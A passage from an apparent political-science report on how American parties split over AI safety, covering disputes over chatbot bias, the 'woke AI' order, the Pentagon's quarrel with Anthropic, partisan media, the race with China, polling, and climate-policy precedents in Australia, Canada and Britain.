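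In 2025 Cruz wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that had joined a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute. His letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, put "safety" in quotation marks and argued that the real aim was a system that could police speech. Cruz also complained that the group had promoted state laws on AI bias "with the goal of preventing 'catastrophic events'", so he treated even talk of catastrophe as part of the bias dispute.

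Conservative campaigners made the same connection. *Initiative #7* (2025), from the conservative media watchdog MRC Free Speech America, lists Biden's AI order among 57 "censorship initiatives". It also criticizes Trump's government for having "simply rebranded" the AI Safety Institute instead of dismantling it.

### Bias and severe harm in the Trump administration's documents

When Trump signed an order on "woke AI" on 23 July 2025, he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, 2025). The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), is milder. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to private customers. Companies can show they are open about any ideological judgments by disclosing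 a model's standing instructions, specifications or test results.

All the order's examples of bad behaviour concern race or gender. In one, a chatbot said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The order uses the phrase "existential threat" only for diversity policy, which it describes as a threat to reliable AI. A senior official also named diversity policy as the "main" target, according to FedScoop.

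Trump's AI Action Plan, released the same day and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), treated bias and severe harm separately. In one passage, the administration tells the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. In another, it describes the workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood" and proposes research on how to interpret and control them. A Republican White House could evidently fund research on severe harm while rejecting work on bias.

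| Document | Bias or censorship | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| Republican platform, July 2024 | Attacks "Radical Leftwing ideas" | Not mentioned in the passage on AI |
| Renaming of the AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | Complains of "censorship" under the guise of national security | Keeps testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks |
| Order on "woke AI", July 2025 | Requires truthful and neutral models in federal purchasing | Not covered, though national security systems may get exceptions |
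| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Removes references to diversity and misinformation from federal guidance | Supports research on control, and evaluations of security risks |
| Missouri's letters to AI companies, July 2025 | Demand records on political bias | Not mentioned |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the renaming, is the clearest example of one document doing both.

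Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' responses to a request to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three of the chatbots put Trump last, according to the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. Bailey asked whether the companies had trained the chatbots to treat political views differently. His letters put government pressure on the companies over what their chatbots produced. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* contrasted this with an inquiry by Jim Jordan, a House Republican who objected to such pressure. Jordan was investigating whether Biden's officials had pressed 16 companies to censor lawful speech in AI products.

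Democrats also changed their usual position when a senator critical of Trump wanted the government to leave AI companies alone. The senator urged the companies to fight Trump's order as unconstitutional, according to *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*.

### "Woke" weapons policy

In early 2026, Trump's officials applied the word "woke" to limits on military use of AI that had little to do with race, gender or political opinion. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already promised in a January speech that "Department of War AI will not be woke" (Angelo 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*).

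Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to blacklist Anthropic over 'woke AI' concerns* (2026) reported that officials seemed to use "woke AI" to mean both liberal bias and any safety protection on a powerful model. Hegseth also planned to use the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for Biden's cancelled reporting requirement, to force Anthropic to supply its technology.

Anthropic did not give in. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left" and "woke" company, according to *Pentagon declares Anthropic AI 'supply chain risk to national security'* (Combs, 2026). His administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026).

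The quarrel affected the government's own safety work. In April Collin Burns, an AI researcher, lost the top job at the renamed safety institute after four days. The Democratic representative Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. Democrats also cared about the politics of Chinese chatbots. Khanna asked why the institute had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the Action Plan had directed it to study.

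The Anthropic dispute is the best evidence that accusations of chatbot bias spread to the debate over severe harm. But it came more than two years after Trump promised to cancel Biden's order, so it cannot explain how the split began. The limits in dispute were a company's terms of use, not a public safety rule, and Hegseth might have fought a supplier that restricted military operations even if nobody had complained about chatbot bias.

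### What studies of political slant find

Several studies support the complaint that chatbots lean left, although their results depend on what they measure. Earlier research had relied heavily on political quizzes, so *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) gave chatbots three political orientation tests but also compared their language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress and examined how they described public figures. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a review of such research, reports that the chatbots' language was closer to that of the Democratic legislators. It also describes a study in which users perceived a left slant in many models and preferred more neutral answers.

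*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans, telling each model to pretend to be a voter and answer in one word. Models built by non-profits leaned more towards the Democrats than those built by companies, and the Grok models from Musk's xAI were on average the most conservative. These differences suggest developers can influence a model's slant. However, a model playing a voter may answer differently from one helping a user write an essay.

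Longer texts show a similar pattern. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes research in which models' writing on disputed issues was much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In another experiment it cites, Trump supporters moved towards Biden after debating with a model. A left slant could therefore influence voters, which gives Republicans a reason to care about it.

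Models can also be biased toward traditional parties on both the left and the right. The same paper describes a test of how well models translated speeches from the European Parliament. They translated speeches by the traditional parties of left and right better than those by the radical left and far right, and they also did badly on speeches by the Greens.

German research is the most useful for comparing countries. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a bias towards parties on the left, especially in larger models. The language of the questions also affected the answers. If biased chatbots were enough to divide parties over AI safety, German parties should have divided too. An explanation of the American divide therefore has to account for why politicians there made chatbot bias part of the argument about safety.

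### Germans and Americans on chatbot moderation

For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans on 1–6 March 2024 and 1,800 Germans on 14–18 March, which allows a direct comparison of voters. The American survey began eight days after Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, when anger about "woke" AI should have been fresh.

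On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very), respondents rated how important four features were when they chose an AI service. "Safety" meant preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content, and "bias mitigation" meant reducing bias so that the service treated groups fairly. Americans rated safety 5.65 on average and bias mitigation 5.54, compared with 5.29 and 4.75 in Germany.

The table shows how much higher supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens rated each feature than everyone else in their country did. The figures control for ideology, age, gender, education, use of AI and support for free speech.

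| Feature | American Democrats (95% confidence interval) | German Greens (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.04 (−0.13 to 0.21) | +0.30 (0.09 to 0.52) |
| Safety | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.38) | +0.31 (0.08 to 0.54) |
| Bias mitigation | +0.05 (−0.17 to 0.26) | +0.40 (0.18 to 0.62) |
| Promoting an ideal picture of society | +0.26 (0.01 to 0.50) | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.54) |

The party effect on bias mitigation was significantly larger in Germany than in the United States, the opposite of what the chatbot-bias explanation predicts. The countries did not clearly differ on the other three features.

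The comparison understates the American party gap because it controls for ideology, which accounts for much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans. Americans rated bias mitigation 0.11 points lower for each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale. An American at 6 would therefore rate it about 0.4 points lower than one at 2, compared with a difference of about 0.6 points in Germany. For safety, the American difference was under 0.2 points and could have been due to chance.

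Americans who strongly supported free speech rated safety about as highly as those who did not. If people had regarded safety filters as censorship, supporters of free speech should have rated safety lower. Few ordinary Americans therefore seem to have shared Trump's suspicion in March 2024. But the survey did not ask about government policy, and its American respondents came from an online panel. Republican voters may also have changed their minds after two more years of speeches about "woke AI".

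### Bias as a cause of the split

The dispute about chatbots started too late to explain why Republicans were already less keen on AI regulation in 2022. The Gemini pictures also came too late to explain Trump's position on Biden's order, since Fortune (2024) reported that he began signalling its repeal soon after Biden signed it. The quarrel over social media came earlier, and could have helped turn a general dislike of regulation into hostility towards AI safety in particular.

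The comparison with other countries only modestly supports the explanation. Republican leaders made content moderation a larger party issue than German politicians did, but German voters were at least as divided over bias in AI as American voters. Britain fits the explanation better, because Labour kept bias and free speech out of its AI institute's work and the parties never fought over the institute.

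Differences within the United States are more informative. A Republican Texas legislator sponsored the first version of the state's general AI bill, which would have made companies liable for "algorithmic discrimination". Cruz attacked it as a left-wing import. Texas Republicans then dropped much of the discrimination material and passed a narrower law in 2025. As with Idaho's law on pretrial software, removing the disputed part made agreement easier. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies about chatbots harming children, while Bailey's complaint about political bias was a Republican cause.

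Cruz's record shows the limits of the bias explanation. He dismissed talk of "catastrophic events" in 2025, but by September 2026 he was negotiating with Democrats over biological and nuclear threats, so his earlier suspicion had not made him oppose every rule about severe harm. The Action Plan's support for research on AI control is further evidence of these limits.

The documents show three politicians, Cruz, Lutnick and Hegseth, using the language of censorship or "wokeness" against people or rules concerned with severe harm. This language probably made Republicans more hostile to Biden's order, to the word "safety" and to particular organisations. There is much less evidence that it made them oppose testing AI for dangerous abilities when Trump's officials did the testing.

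### Separate news audiences

Politicians need outlets that carry their arguments to supporters, and American conservatives and liberals often follow different ones. In *Network Propaganda* (2018), Benkler, Faris and Roberts mapped American political news by tracing which outlets linked to one another and which stories people shared on social media. Conservative outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart formed a separate cluster. The other outlets ranged from the centre to the left, with traditional news organisations at their core. A claim popular among conservatives could therefore circulate with little correction from outlets outside the cluster.

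In *How Polarized Are Online and Offline News Audiences?* (2020), Fletcher, Cornia and Nielsen used surveys from 12 countries to work out the average political position of each outlet's audience, then measured how far apart those audiences were. American audiences were among the most divided, which is consistent with partisan media helping to polarize AI safety policy in the United States.

Measures based on news outlets miss part of the audience. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that Americans were more likely to get news from social media and video sites (54%) than from television (50%). About a fifth had recently seen or heard news or commentary from the podcaster Joe Rogan. Technology investors can reach such audiences without going through journalists. In November 2024, Marc Andreessen complained on Rogan's show about the Biden administration's plans to control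 AI, and David Sacks had his own popular podcast.

Parliamentary democracies also have partisan news. Britain has national newspapers that openly support the left or the right, and Rupert Murdoch's family has controlled Fox News as well as leading papers in Britain and Australia. British broadcasters must be impartial, which may limit the newspapers' effect. Still, the main parties in Britain and Australia have not divided over AI safety despite this partisan press.

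### How partisan outlets cover AI

The clearest American evidence on coverage comes from *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023), which used software to score the emotional tone of more than 7,500 articles on AI that liberal and conservative outlets published between May 2019 and May 2021. The liberal outlets were more negative about AI, largely because they worried it would worsen racial, gender and other social inequalities. Their coverage became more negative after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, when racial injustice dominated the news.

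The outlets had therefore diverged over AI and bias before Biden signed his order, which fits the media explanation. But the difference in coverage had not produced a comparable difference in politicians' worries. In the survey of state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, nearly equal shares of Democrats and Republicans called AI's risks a major concern.

In *An Industry-Led Debate?* (2018), Brennen, Howard and Nielsen found a similar divide in 760 articles published by six British outlets over eight months. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics, investment and national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. Much the same subjects later divided Republicans from Democrats, but the main British parties did not organise against each other over AI safety.

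Both studies analysed articles published before ChatGPT's release, and neither focused on catastrophic risk. Scoring articles by tone with software would also make the present dispute hard to study, because fierce articles about "woke" chatbots and about AI-made weapons would both count as negative. A better study would record which danger each article described and whether the article supported a rule against it.

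### Conservative warnings about AI

Conservative outlets have published many warnings about AI, so they have not simply taught their audiences that it is harmless. Conservatives have warned that AI will damage children, destroy jobs and take the place of faith and family. It is harder to determine what they want the government to do.

Blaze Media's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary*, published before the 2024 election, reported a poll in which Republicans were more sceptical than Democrats about AI's effect on society. It also dismissed "science-fiction stories of rogue intelligence run amok", warned that campaigners wanted to use regulation to control AI, and advised conservatives to have "information weapons" of their own. The article could leave a reader more afraid of AI and less willing to let the government regulate it.

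Other conservatives drew the opposite conclusion. Glenn Beck, who founded the Blaze, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a public call in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. Free-market conservatives have attacked this side of the movement. Lexington Institute's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement* quotes a critic who thought one manifesto on protecting families from technology hinted at "sweeping government interventions". Conservative media therefore carry arguments about AI among Republicans as well as against Democrats.

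Partisan television can change what viewers believe. In *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2022) paid a randomly chosen group of regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020. The viewers changed some of their beliefs about subjects that the two channels covered differently, such as the pandemic and voting by mail, but the effects faded after the payments ended. Television could affect beliefs about AI safety in the same way if the channels covered it often and in different terms.

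Separate media audiences existed long before the split over AI safety, so they cannot explain why it happened between 2023 and 2025, though they could have helped spread a message once a politician had introduced it. Despite these separate audiences, voters in the two parties were still almost equally worried about AI in general in June 2025.

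## The race with China: speeches, policy documents and trade-off questions

Democrats and Republicans who fear AI equally can still disagree about slowing it down if one side is more afraid of losing to China. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes his refusal to slow development to the rivalry with China.

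Democrats also talk about the race with China, so the argument can explain the split only if the parties believe it to different degrees or draw different conclusions from it.

### How a political issue becomes a question of survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). On most political issues, a government bargains, weighing one good against another. Securitization happens when someone persuades an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something the audience values. Bargaining then looks irresponsible, and the government can do things people would not normally accept, such as acting in secret or bypassing the legislature. The danger need not be real, but if the audience rejects the claim, the theory counts it only as an attempt at securitization.

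In the fight over state AI laws, Trump, Cruz, Sacks and companies all said that China threatened American leadership in AI. In March 2025, OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The argument also has to link AI leadership to national security, because losing the lead is not the same as losing a war. Mike Johnson made that link in September 2026, when he said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat".

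Congress was the most important audience for this argument. Abiri notes that supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race with China without it. The Senate rejected the ban 99–1. Many of the senators who voted against it may have believed in the race but thought the ban was a bad way to win it.

Trump's December 2025 order against state laws resembles the exceptional measures in the theory because it came after Congress had refused to act, but presidents also issue orders on many subjects that nobody considers a matter of survival. A bill debated by a House committee in January 2026 is a clearer example. It would let the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries that process minerals needed for AI chips. The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, told members that the country "is in an AI arms race with China",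 according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*.

People who warn that AI itself could destroy humanity also use the language of survival, but they want to protect everyone, not just one country. Scholars call this macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that the two kinds of warning sometimes support the same policy. For example, if the government makes companies protect their models from Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to get. The two kinds of warning conflict over speed, because a country that fears losing a race has a reason to take less care.

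Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also tagged themes in 25 American texts on AI, including official documents, experts' statements and news articles. They distinguish talk of threats, which usually involves an enemy and urgent action, from talk of risks, which calls for continuing precautions. In Biden's 2023 order, about 20% of the tags concerned regulation and under 2% concerned military uses. In a report from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3% concerned regulation and 11% military uses, and the report mentioned China 696 times.

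Most of the texts about threats date from Trump's first term and most of those about risks from Biden's, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this comparison inconclusive. A national security commission will write about rivals and weapons whichever party holds the White House.

### What each party wants to do about the race

Ted Cruz warned against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia at a Senate hearing in 2016, years before the parties split over AI safety. By 2023 this concern was common in both parties. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes an "AI nationalism" that linked AI to American business and democracy and left little room for criticism. Blumenthal and Hawley, who led those hearings, still wanted strict rules, and in September 2023 they proposed a licensing system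 for advanced models.

The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". It told agencies to bring in skilled foreign workers faster and to speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and it told intelligence agencies to look for foreign threats to American AI companies. The AI Safety Institute was to lead voluntary tests of frontier models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that act on their own. Biden's officials argued that such tests would help preserve American leadership.

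Trump's officials called their July 2025 plan *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Ford (2025) summarised its three parts as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. On the government's website for the plan, the innovation section begins with "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted faster building and some testing of frontier models. They differed more over what threatened the country's lead. Biden's officials worried about theft, shortages of skilled people and unsafe systems, while Trump's worried most about regulation.

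In early 2026 members of Congress used the race with China to argue for a wide range of policies, Roll Call reported. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wanted more coal production to power data centres. Guthrie had contrasted how fast China and the United States build railways at a hearing on broadband permits. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agreed that the country must lead but accused Trump of "ceding our advantages" by letting companies sell some AI chips to China. Meeks was promoting a bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips.

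Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that politicians used it "to unlock" other policies, including preemption, which should be judged on their own merits. Even some Republicans had tired of the phrase. Blake Moore of Utah worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy.

Export controls do not divide the parties neatly. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, supported a bill to make certain chips report their location so that officials could tell if someone had diverted them. The idea had support from both parties. Mast, like Meeks, thought it foolish to give China any advantage.

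The difference over speed was clearer by September 2026. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down". Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want to lose the lead. Trump treated China as the reason not to slow down, but Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged him to negotiate common standards for frontier AI with Xi Jinping, including ways to verify that both countries complied. In their letter, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they argued that "protecting American safety and leadership in AI" would require international cooperation.

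### Polls on safety and the lead

Pollsters have asked Americans about the race in different ways. Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults on 22–28 June how important it was for the country to lead in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Other pollsters made people choose between safety and speed. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, and Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) summarises a Politico poll.

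| Source and date of poll | What the pollster asked about | Result | Party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | How important it is for the US to be "the world's leader" in developing AI | 43% extremely or very important | 54% of Republicans, 34% of Democrats |
| Balara, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Majorities of both parties careful, Republicans keener on speed |
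| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might go to China | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against, but more opposition than among Democrats |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split | Trump voters put more weight on the lead |

The 80% in the Fox News poll is compatible with the split in the Politico poll because the questions differed. Fox News offered a "careful approach" without mentioning any possible drawback, so someone who thinks careful development is the best way to beat China could choose it. In the Politico poll, people had to consider falling behind, and caution was much less popular, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The polls were also nine months apart, so opinion may have changed between them.

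Pew's question gives the opposite impression from Fox News' because it does not mention any downside to leading. Many of the 54% of Republicans who consider the lead important probably also want safety rules. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress, but most people in each party also preferred stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and a lead but mostly choose safety when they can't have both.

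A September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling organisation, asked about several priorities separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with little difference between the parties. Slightly under half said the same of competing with China, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call that competition important. Republicans were also less worried about speed, with 54% saying AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

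The parties therefore agree about human control but not about competition and speed. We would expect this if the race with China made some Republicans reluctant to slow down, but it doesn't prove that the race had this effect. Republicans who already disliked regulation may have adopted the China argument because it supported their view, or because Trump kept repeating it.

Two other results in the Pew survey complicate the headline of Goddard's article, which says that fear of China is driving polarization. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was already ahead (43% against 30%), but less likely to think leading was important. The age gap on that second question was also larger than the party gap (30 points against 20), with 56% of people aged 65 and over considering the lead extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

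A better experiment would randomly vary what people are told stricter rules would do to the American lead over China. Some would read that the rules would leave the lead unchanged, others that the rules would halve it, and others that China would overtake the United States. If Republican support for rules fell much faster than Democratic support as the predicted loss grew, that would be stronger evidence that the race is a cause of the party gap.

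### Does racing make safety harder?

Abiri argues that politicians in many countries have accepted a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. Each country that removes its rules gives its rivals a reason to remove theirs, until all are less safe. He calls the result "mutually assured deregulation".

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true. The first is that a faster country can keep its lead. He doubts this because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. The second is that rules slow companies down a great deal. Against this, he cites the car industry, where environmental standards helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. The third is that a country gains more security from speed than it loses by removing safeguards against cyberattacks,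 biological weapons and systems that nobody can control.

The car example supports testing and reporting rules better than it supports a pause. A well-designed test may take up little of a laboratory's time and may help it find faults. A limit on how fast models improve is meant to slow the laboratory down, so China could catch up if it ignored the limit.

Other critics think talk of a race is itself harmful. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy and quotes Sam Altman warning of new cyberweapons if China took the lead. By September 2026, Altman was backing a slowdown. *Yellow Techno-Peril* argues that the American story of an arms race with China relies on racial stereotypes, and notes earlier warnings that this story undermines safe development.

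The usual reply is that a lead allows more time for safety. Presidents of both parties have made versions of this argument. Biden argued in his memorandum that American leadership would let like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, and Trump said in September 2026 that winning would help address the risks.

If American laboratories were six months ahead of Chinese ones, they could stop for up to six months to make a dangerous model safer without losing the lead, provided the Chinese laboratories kept to their previous speed. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would use up to half of that time. With a two-month lead, the same wait could put China in front. Preventing espionage therefore matters for safety, because a stolen model could end the lead immediately.

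The reply works only if the leading country is willing to use the time its lead provides. Trump believed that the United States was ahead and still refused to slow down. A lead provides no extra time if the country holding it always considers it too valuable to give up. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, proposed that the two countries slow down together, which would preserve the gap between them. This would work only if each could check what the other was doing.

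### Allies that cannot expect to lead

Many American allies also worry about China. Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in 2018, Britain decided to remove it in 2020, and Canada announced a ban in 2022. But none of these countries can expect to build the world's most powerful AI, so their politicians can warn that rules would drive away investment or make the country dependent on others, but not that rules would keep it from being first.

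British Conservatives still warn, as American Republicans do, that restraint would help hostile states, and Labour ministers want Britain to become a leader in AI. The idea of a race seems to have made both parties more cautious about new laws rather than dividing them.

Taiwan is a harder test, because China claims the island and the main dispute between Taiwan's parties is over relations with China. The DPP is more wary of Beijing than the KMT, which favours closer ties. If fear of China were enough to split parties over AI, it should have split Taiwan's. Instead they agreed on a basic AI law, although it required so little of companies that neither party could easily claim it would help China.

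South Korea's government wants the country to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, so its politicians do have a place in the AI race to compete for. Its parties still voted almost unanimously for the country's AI law.

Governments also differ in how they think of AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compared the language of policy documents in the United States, the European Union and China. It found that EU institutions treated AI as a product to certify, while American ones treated it as a system to improve through the market. A politician who thinks of AI as a product can demand a safety certificate without asking who is ahead in the AI race. But the study compared governments, not parties, so it offers only indirect evidence about why European parties have not split over AI safety.

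### A cause of the split or a way of arguing about it

Cruz was warning about China in 2016, and Trump's 2019 order on AI included a section on protecting the American advantage. The idea of a race with China therefore came before the split, and it was popular in both parties for years without dividing them. After the parties began to disagree over regulation, Republican leaders seem to have used the race more directly as an argument against safety rules.

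Comparing countries gives the explanation some support. The United States is the only democracy with a realistic chance of leading in AI, and the only one considered here whose parties have split over it. But talk of China is also common in Britain and unavoidable in Taiwan, and it did not divide the parties there over AI.

Fear of China does not reliably make Republicans oppose AI rules. Josh Hawley, who introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut most AI ties with China, is also one of the Republicans most in favour of regulating AI at home. Legislators in Idaho and Texas passed AI laws despite warnings from Washington that state rules would help China. Older Americans care much more than younger ones about staying ahead of China in AI, but nobody has shown that this has made them a bloc against safety rules.

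The evidence that the race with China shapes politicians' positions is strongest on the question of how fast to develop AI. Politicians had other reasons to support most of the policies they defend by pointing to China, such as more coal, fewer permits or tighter export controls, so the race mainly gives each party a patriotic argument for what it already wanted. But even a politician who accepts that frontier AI is dangerous can oppose slowing it for fear of China. The LessWrong scoring of congressional statements found a few Republicans who took AGI seriously but worried only about losing the race.

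Fear of losing the race to China is a weaker argument against testing models than against slowing their development, because testing need not take much time. Cruz and Thune were willing to negotiate over precautions, and Trump had invited companies to submit models for review. The race probably divided the parties more over a slowdown than over whether the government should examine dangerous models.

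## Which causes could spread: the climate precedent and early signs abroad

Parties in Australia, Canada and Britain have already divided over climate policy, even though those countries have no separately elected presidents or super PACs. Like AI safety policy, climate policy requires governments to accept costs now to prevent severe harm later. How those parties divided is therefore the best available guide to how a split over AI could start outside the United States.

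### Australia's carbon price, 2009 to 2014

According to *Australian climate change policy to 2015* (Talberg, Hui and Loynes, 2016), Australia set up the world's first government agency dedicated to cutting greenhouse gases. At the 2007 election, both main parties promised an emissions trading scheme, in which the government limits total emissions and companies trade permits to emit.

Labor won, and it introduced its bill in May 2009. Labor had no Senate majority and the Greens thought the scheme too weak, so it needed votes from the Liberals, the larger party in the conservative Coalition. In late November the Liberal leader, Malcolm Turnbull, agreed to a version with large concessions for mining and farming.

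The deal lasted about a week. On 1 December Liberal members of parliament replaced Turnbull with Tony Abbott, a climate sceptic, by 42 votes to 41, and then dropped emissions trading from party policy (The Irish Times, *Australian senate rejects climate plan again*). The Senate rejected the bill 41–33 the next day (Sullivan, 2009, *Australia's Parliament defeats global warming bill*). Only two Liberal senators defied Abbott and voted for it (Sustainability Matters, 2009, *CPRS defeated again*). The five Greens also voted against the bill, which would have passed 38–36 with their support.

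Labor's next leader, Julia Gillard, promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. She then needed the Greens' support to stay in office and announced a fixed carbon price, which the lower house passed 74–72 in 2011. Large companies paid A$23 a tonne from 2012 (World Book, *Australia Repeals Carbon Emissions Measure*, 2014). The broken promise and Abbott's slogan "axe the tax" wore down her government, according to AFP's *Australia abolishes divisive carbon tax* (2014).

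Abbott won the 2013 election. The Senate rejected his repeal of the carbon tax twice before passing it 39–32 on 17 July 2014, with votes from a small party led by the mining magnate Clive Palmer. Abbott said households would save an average of A$550 a year (Davis, *Carbon tax finally repealed*, 2014). The mining company BHP Billiton welcomed the repeal (HeraldLIVE, *Australia abolishes divisive carbon tax*, 2014).

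Kellow (2017) blames this history on the nature of the issue and parties' exploitation of it, rather than on Australia's parliamentary institutions. Republicans in the US Senate said Australia's repeal of its carbon tax showed how unpopular such policies were around the world, according to *Australia repeals its carbon tax and triggers an international debate*.

### Canada's consumer carbon tax

Canadian parties have attacked carbon taxes from both the left and the right. In 2008 the federal Conservatives called a Liberal plan a "tax on everything". In British Columbia, the left-wing New Democrats ran an "Axe the Tax" campaign in 2009 against a carbon tax introduced by a centre-right government, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *A eulogy for carbon pricing and what comes next*.

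Justin Trudeau's Liberal government set Canada's national minimum carbon price at C$20 a tonne in 2019. At the 2021 election the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, also promised a consumer carbon price, so the two main parties briefly agreed in principle on pricing carbon. Conservative MPs removed O'Toole as leader in early 2022, and Pierre Poilievre won the leadership that September on a promise to scrap the tax. His no-confidence motion over the tax failed by 204 votes to 116 in March 2024.

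Canada's consumer carbon tax cost little overall. It added 0.1% to 0.15% a year to consumer prices, according to the Bank of Canada's *How removing the consumer carbon tax affects inflation* (2025), and most Canadians got at least as much back in rebates (Resources for the Future's *The End of Canada's Carbon Price*). But by 2024 drivers were paying about 18 cents a litre in carbon tax while the cost of living was rising. The Liberals also weakened their case for the tax in 2023, when their members from the Atlantic provinces secured an exemption for home heating oil (MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon*).

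The Liberals ended the dispute over the consumer carbon tax by giving in. Mark Carney cut the tax to zero on the day he became prime minister in March 2025, saying it had become "too divisive". The charge on large industrial emitters stayed, and Poilievre began attacking that instead, The Narwhal reported.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

In October 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for the Climate Change Act and five voted against, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025). No Labour MPs opposed it, so the share of voting MPs who opposed the Act differed by about 4 percentage points between the parties. The Act set a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050, with interim limits called carbon budgets.

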